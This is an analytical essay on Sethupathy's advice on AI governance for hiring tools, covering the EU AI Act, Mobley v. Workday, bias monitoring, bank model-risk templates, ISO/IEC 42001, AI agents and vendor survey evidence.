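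Sethupathy has been urging companies to prepare for the EU AI Act since March 13, 2024, the day the European Parliament approved it. *The Landmark EU AI Act Is Approved. Now What?* (Sethupathy, 2024), published that day, was addressed to company leaders and covered how to comply. In an article on the act for Built In, a technology site, he advised companies to start by understanding the risk classifications. That is sensible, since the classification determines nearly everything else, and a tool that filters job applications is easy to classify. *FairNow's AI Governance Platform Helps Organizations*, company publicity in Silicon Canals, quotes him as saying that the firm's platform "simplifies compliance."

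He was less accurate about the fines. In the March 2024 interview he put them at up to 6% of annual revenue, a figure from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The final act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover according to deepset's *EU AI Act Guide*, are for prohibited practices such as software that reads workers' emotions. Breaches of the high-risk duties, the main concern for most hiring vendors, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, a figure that Regulia's *EU AI Act Risk Classification* also gives. Sowash calculated on air that a 6% fine would cost Workday, a large seller of HR software, $420 million. A 3% fine on the same revenue would be $210 million. Sethupathy did say he expected actual fines to be lower than the maximum.

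He also told listeners that companies would have about a year to get their bias testing in order. The final act set a different deadline for hiring tools, and Law & More's *EU AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment to December 2, 2027. A company that followed his timetable would have finished more than two years before the rules apply. No employer or vendor has yet had to meet the hiring duties, so it is too soon to say whether the European model works better than New York's.

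### Is the vendor liable? *Mobley v. Workday*

In October 2023 Sethupathy thought that if several of a vendor's customers got into legal trouble over its tool, the vendor was "probably not on the hook", though its reputation would suffer. His example was a lawsuit against Workday, and he mentioned some debate about whether the case was "contrived". By March 2024 he was rightly calling it one of the big test cases.

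Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after, according to Sethupathy, dozens of employers that used its software rejected him. In January 2024 a judge dismissed the first version of the claim without deciding whether the software was biased. The difficulty was that Workday was not the company doing the hiring. Mobley filed an amended claim in February.

That July, US District Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had given it their traditional task of screening out applicants. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide.

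The ruling of June 22, 2026, widened the case again. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws don't apply when it screens people outside California for jobs elsewhere. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this position "odd" at the hearing because it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of foreign countries. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. California's discrimination laws may therefore apply to a California-based vendor's software wherever it is used, regardless of other states' laws.

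Lin also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. New York City's bias audits do not have to test for this. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

None of these rulings establishes that Workday discriminated against anyone. At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged conduct, if it occurred, would break the law. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The courts also have yet to decide how to divide liability between a vendor and the employers that use its product.

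The case rests on ordinary discrimination law and doesn't depend on an AI act. Sethupathy made the same point in March 2024, when he said that federal employment law already applied to software and that companies shouldn't wait for new legislation. His view of existing law has held up better than his forecast about the new legislation.

Colorado's new act partly settles who is to blame in discrimination claims under the state's law. A vendor can be liable if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended, marketed or configured it, and the court must divide fault according to each side's share. The vendor is not liable if the employer used the tool for something else. Sethupathy's 2023 answer is therefore right about misuse by customers but wrong about normal use. The act also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception that protects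 vendors whose customers misuse a properly documented tool.

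## From one-off audits to continuous governance, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Sethupathy told Sowash and Cheesman that a bias audit is "like a bandaid". He said dozens of firms would soon offer one, but putting a bandaid on a scratch doesn't make anyone a doctor. FairNow sold audits too, so he was playing down one of its products in favour of a larger one, but his argument is sound, because an audit tests one tool on one period's data, and only if the employer knows it has the tool. Sethupathy said he had asked dozens of HR executives how many models their departments used, and he knew from talking to their staff that none had given the right number.

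### One tool, step by step

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks CVs for store manager jobs. Under Sethupathy's programme, the retailer first enters the tool in an AI inventory. In *What is AI governance, and why does it matter?*, Sethupathy (2026) wants each entry to state what the system does, who is responsible for it, whether it is high-risk, and what its inputs and outputs are. If HR discovers while filling in the entry that one region also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, without approval, that use needs its own assessment. In *AI Governance vs. Data Governance*, Sethupathy (2025) put clear ownership first instead, but the order hardly matters, because an entry without an owner soon goes out of date.

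The retailer then sets a risk level according to whom the tool affects and how. Someone can lose out on a job because of a bad ranking, so this tool is high-risk. Sethupathy's contrasting example was a person idly chatting with a generative AI system. But he pointed out on The Chad and Cheese Podcast in March 2024 that chatbots can also do damage. Air Canada's chatbot had described a discount policy that didn't exist, a customer bought a ticket because of it, and the airline was liable. The retailer should therefore rate each use of a system rather than each type of software.

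Sethupathy bases the controls on the level of risk. For high-risk models he wants a validation report, a bias audit, an explainability report and a check against the relevant laws. In *AI Governance Interview*, an interview with Reich Pogladic (2024) for the software company LeanIX, he said low- and medium-risk uses need "only minimal governance". A chatbot that tells staff how much holiday they have left might get an inventory entry and an occasional check.

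Before switching on the CV tool, the retailer tests it on last year's applications. The tool passes 40% of the men and 34% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.85. The retailer had decided to investigate any ratio below 0.8, so the tool goes live. In his 2026 article, Sethupathy tells companies to document their thresholds but doesn't suggest any.

Three months later the vendor updates the model. The tool still passes 40% of men but now only 28% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.70. If 500 women apply each month, the tool rejects 30 more of them than it did before the update. A monthly check would catch the problem after about 30 extra rejections. The yearly audit New York City requires might not catch it for nine months, after 270 extra rejections.

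Monthly checks work less well for small employers. If only 50 women apply each month, the same change means 14 pass instead of 17, which could easily be chance. An employer that investigates every dip of that size will waste a lot of time on false alarms.

The response to a real alarm depends partly on who controls the model. In the 2026 article's example, an HR technology company finds demographic differences in its CV screener's results, and its developers recalibrate the model. Our retailer can't do that because the vendor controls the model. It also can't set a lower cutoff for women, because US law forbids different cutoffs by sex or race. It can ask the vendor to restore the old version, have recruiters read more of the CVs, or turn the tool off.

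Sethupathy would leave such decisions to senior people. He said in March 2024 that no business tries to reduce its risk to zero, so someone with authority has to weigh risk against reward. He later proposed giving one person ultimate responsibility, supported by a council from data science, legal, risk and the business. In his example, business owners approve uses of AI, and legal and risk staff review them. Without that review, a head of recruiting with vacancies to fill could approve a tool that nobody else had examined.

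Senior people should also decide which uses to refuse, such as Sethupathy's example of predicting which employees will quit. He said such a model damages trust and gives people a reason to game it. They might act restless to get a raise, for instance. The model could be a bad idea even if it were accurate, treated men and women alike and passed every test in his programme.

### The bank controls he copied

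The programme comes from banking. At Capital One, Sethupathy saw how closely banks controlled their lending models, and he expected similar controls to spread to hiring, health and insurance. In 2024 he told Reich Pogladic that SR 11-7, US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on models, offered "a good template".

In *Future of AI Governance*, FairNow's lead data scientist, Jordan (2025), describes how banks managed the risks of using models. They documented each model's purpose and design and tested its accuracy and stability. Validators from outside the developers' reporting line then checked each model, examining more critical models more closely. The board of directors was responsible for the whole programme. Jordan says overreliance on flawed models helped cause the 2007–08 financial crisis and the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

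This history explains why the template has a gap on bias. The guidance was mainly meant to stop bad models from costing banks money, and a lending model can be profitable while turning away creditworthy women. Separate laws forbid discrimination in lending. In 2023 Sethupathy conflated the guidance with these laws when he credited the laws with making banks govern their models well. Jordan says more clearly that AI governance has to cover bias and other risks that were not SR 11-7's main concern.

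Hiring models are also harder to check. Banks compare a model's predictions with what later happened, such as which borrowers repaid. An employer often has only a manager's rating of the people it hired, and that rating may be biased. Neither banks nor employers learn how the people they rejected would have done. Many employers also lack the race and gender data they need to test for bias, as the Cornell researchers found in New York.

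The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to validate and monitor the models they buy from vendors, even when the vendors keep their code and data secret. Large banks have specialists for this, but most HR departments don't. Sethupathy said in March 2024 that monitoring by hand would take a big data science team. He recommends automated monitoring, which he sells, and contracts that require vendors to provide documentation and test results.

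The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on April 17, has since replaced SR 11-7, Sethupathy's template. It still covers inventories, validation and monitoring, and it focuses effort on the models that matter most, as Sethupathy recommends. But it is not enforceable, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its standard for validation is rigour and effectiveness rather than the validators' place in the organisation.

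More importantly for his current work, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, another bank regulator, promised that a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. A company can still copy how banks govern a CV-ranking model, but the guidance gives it little specific help with agents.

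### What a certificate is worth

Sethupathy hoped a market standard would spare companies from handling dozens of laws one at a time. His precedent was SOC 2, a standard for how companies protect customers' data. No law requires it, but corporate buyers ask for it before they sign a contract, so software vendors comply. In 2023 he expected ISO/IEC 42001, or something like it, to spread in the same way and to cover "90% of what I need to do." In March 2024 Sowash suggested regulators could adopt the standard. Sethupathy partly agreed, but warned that a certified company would still have to satisfy each law to avoid a fine.

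The warning was right, and 90% is far too high for American hiring law. New York City requires impact ratios from an independent auditor, and Colorado will require notices, explanations and human reviews, none of which a certificate provides. The standard is closer to the EU's duties on risk management and documentation. Colorado's 2024 act would have supported his argument, because it made following a recognised framework part of a legal defence, but legislators repealed it.

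Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system. The certifier checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio. In 2023 Sethupathy described the standard as certifying that AI systems are responsible, which overstates what certification covers.

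According to FairNow (2025), the recruiting company Cielo used its platform to gain certification while governing more than 50 AI systems, some of them vendors' tools inside hiring workflows. Sethupathy said Cielo's customers could trust that its commitment to responsible AI was genuine. But the announcement gives no selection rates or impact ratios for any of these systems.

Cielo sells its services to other companies, so its decision to get certified fits the procurement theory, though one example isn't enough to show that the standard is spreading as SOC 2 did. Some executives at a roundtable described in HotTopics' *Leading with speed and assurance* valued ISO/IEC 42001 as a consistent way of thinking, not as a solution to every governance problem, which seems about right.

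The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance with no certificate, and companies can use whichever parts suit them. It overlaps with the ISO standard, and Sethupathy told Sowash that the standard had NIST's framework embedded in it. But different bodies wrote the two documents, and a company can follow either without the other.

### From hiring tools to AI agents

FairNow began with HR, but by March 2024 it was testing chatbots for bias and invented answers. That October, Sethupathy was advising companies on all kinds of AI, including employees' use of ChatGPT. He suggested blocking some websites, requiring approval for outside tools and keeping logs to check whether staff were sharing personal data or company secrets.

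On October 22, 2025, AuditBoard (2025) announced an agreement to buy FairNow, which would add FairNow's AI inventory and compliance software to AuditBoard's platform for auditors and risk managers. Sethupathy said in the announcement that governance would be "the key enabler in the age of AI". AuditBoard changed its name to Optro in March 2026 (Optro, 2026).

Sethupathy has turned towards AI agents. In a 2025 interview at an AuditBoard event, published by SiliconANGLE as *As AI outpaces oversight, enterprises see smart governance as the road ahead*, he said he expected companies to run dozens or hundreds of AI systems in roles that people once held. On an AuditBoard podcast in 2026, he organised governance around policies, processes and people, and said that agents increase the risks to performance, security and transparency.

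Monitoring can also catch an agent's mistakes too late. A recruiter can review a ranked list before any applicant hears back. If the retailer replaces its ranking tool with an agent that emails rejections itself, even a daily check happens after the emails have gone out. An unsigned report from Optro makes this point about agents in general, and says 30% of organisations have never tested for an agent's failure. The retailer would need a control that acts before the email is sent, such as a recruiter's approval, but this would reduce the time the agent saves.

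### The survey and the claim about speed

Sethupathy told Reich Pogladic that governance, "if done well, actually accelerates innovation", because lack of trust is the main barrier to adopting AI. He cited an analysis in which more than 55% of Fortune 500 companies flagged AI as a potential risk, up steeply from a year earlier. This is weak evidence of such a barrier, since a company has more reason to flag AI as a risk once it has started using it.

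He also argued from experience that companies adding governance late often have to switch vendors or rebuild models. This is plausible, since the retailer would rather find out before signing the contract than two years later that its vendor refuses to share test results.

In March 2026 he cited Optro's own survey as new support for the claim. He said in the release from Optro (2026) that "our research shows" organisations move faster and more securely when they build in monitoring and oversight. The survey covered 822 people in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to Mid-East.Info's *75% of Firms to Boost GRC Investments*, respondents came from an online panel, with quotas for location and role, and worked at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. All of them made or influenced purchasing decisions in audit, compliance or IT, so Optro was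 asking potential customers about a problem that its software is meant to solve.

| Optro's survey, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI in core operations or several functions | 85% |
| Have comprehensive visibility into employees' AI use | 25% |
| Had incidents of inaccurate AI output in the past year | 40% |
| Had AI-related data breaches in the past year | 27% |
| Put AI governance tools among their top investment priorities | 43% |

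The release gives no figures on speed, such as how long companies take to launch a system with and without governance. The first two rows suggest that most companies adopted AI without waiting for much oversight. Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps* reports that only 34% of organisations keep a formal inventory of AI models, the first step in Sethupathy's programme. Its figures appear to come from the same survey.

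Surveys by other companies also show that businesses are adopting agents without trusting them much. In July 2026 FutureCIO's *Study finds 86% of enterprises have deployed AI agents* (2026) reported that only 34% of organisations trusted their agents' actions. Lack of trust has more effect on what companies let agents do than on whether they adopt them. In a 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work. So better governance might lead a company to give agents more important jobs, even if it isn't why the company adopts them.

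Some evidence supports this weaker claim. MyChesCo's *Boomi Study Finds AI Trust Gap Persists Despite Enterprise Adoption* reports that, in the study behind FutureCIO's figures, 55% of the organisations with the best control over their agents had high confidence in them, against 22% of the least prepared. The organisations with better control were also more cautious. According to KPMG, agent use rose from 12% of organisations in 2024 to 54% in early 2026, while the share requiring people to validate agents' output rose from 22% to 63% in a year. Oversight evidently didn't stop adoption, but companies may have added checks because they had more agents.

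None of this evidence is fully independent. Boomi, which commissioned the July study, sells software for connecting business systems. The software company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the 2025 survey, and KPMG advises companies on AI. Well-run companies may also be good at both governance and launching software, which complicates the comparisons and is a problem Sethupathy dealt with in his offshoring paper. A fairer test would introduce the same governance programme in some divisions of a company before others and compare how quickly each put new AI systems into use.

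The qualifier "if done well" also makes his claim hard to disprove. He concedes that disorganised governance hinders innovation, so a supporter could blame any slow programme on poor execution. Testing the claim would require defining good governance before measuring speed.

### Paperwork and harm

Critics object that compliance programmes produce documents without protecting anyone, and Sethupathy's company, AuditBoard, has published some support for this. Its 2025 report *From blueprint to reality*, commissioned from the consultancy Panterra, found that most organisations have AI policies but few have operational controls. AuditBoard also reported from the same research that 92% of respondents were confident in their visibility into third-party AI use, while only two-thirds of organisations formally assessed the risks of such AI.

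In his 2025 article, Sethupathy answers both this objection and the complaint about red tape. He wrote that governance should be "a guardrail, not a gate", and that having policies is not enough because a company needs to know whether they work. Optro's *Bridging the AI oversight gap*, a webinar in which he appears, likewise recommends replacing "paper-based" policies with automated controls inside everyday workflows. For the CV tool, that could mean software that pauses the rankings when the impact ratio falls below 0.8, instead of a policy requiring someone to check the ratio.

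That is a good reply in principle, but two of the three measures he suggests would not show whether applicants are better off: the share of models audited for fairness and the number of data access requests handled within policy. A company could audit every model, find a ratio of 0.6 in each and still score 100% on the first measure. The third, the time taken to fix a known risk, is better because a biased tool does more damage the longer it runs.

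Counting incidents doesn't show whether monitoring helps either, because a company that starts monitoring will probably find more of them. The retailer could instead estimate how many extra women its tool rejected before someone fixed it. A monthly check that catches the faulty update after 30 extra rejections instead of 270 prevents 240 of them, if the retailer stops using the updated model as soon as the check detects the problem.
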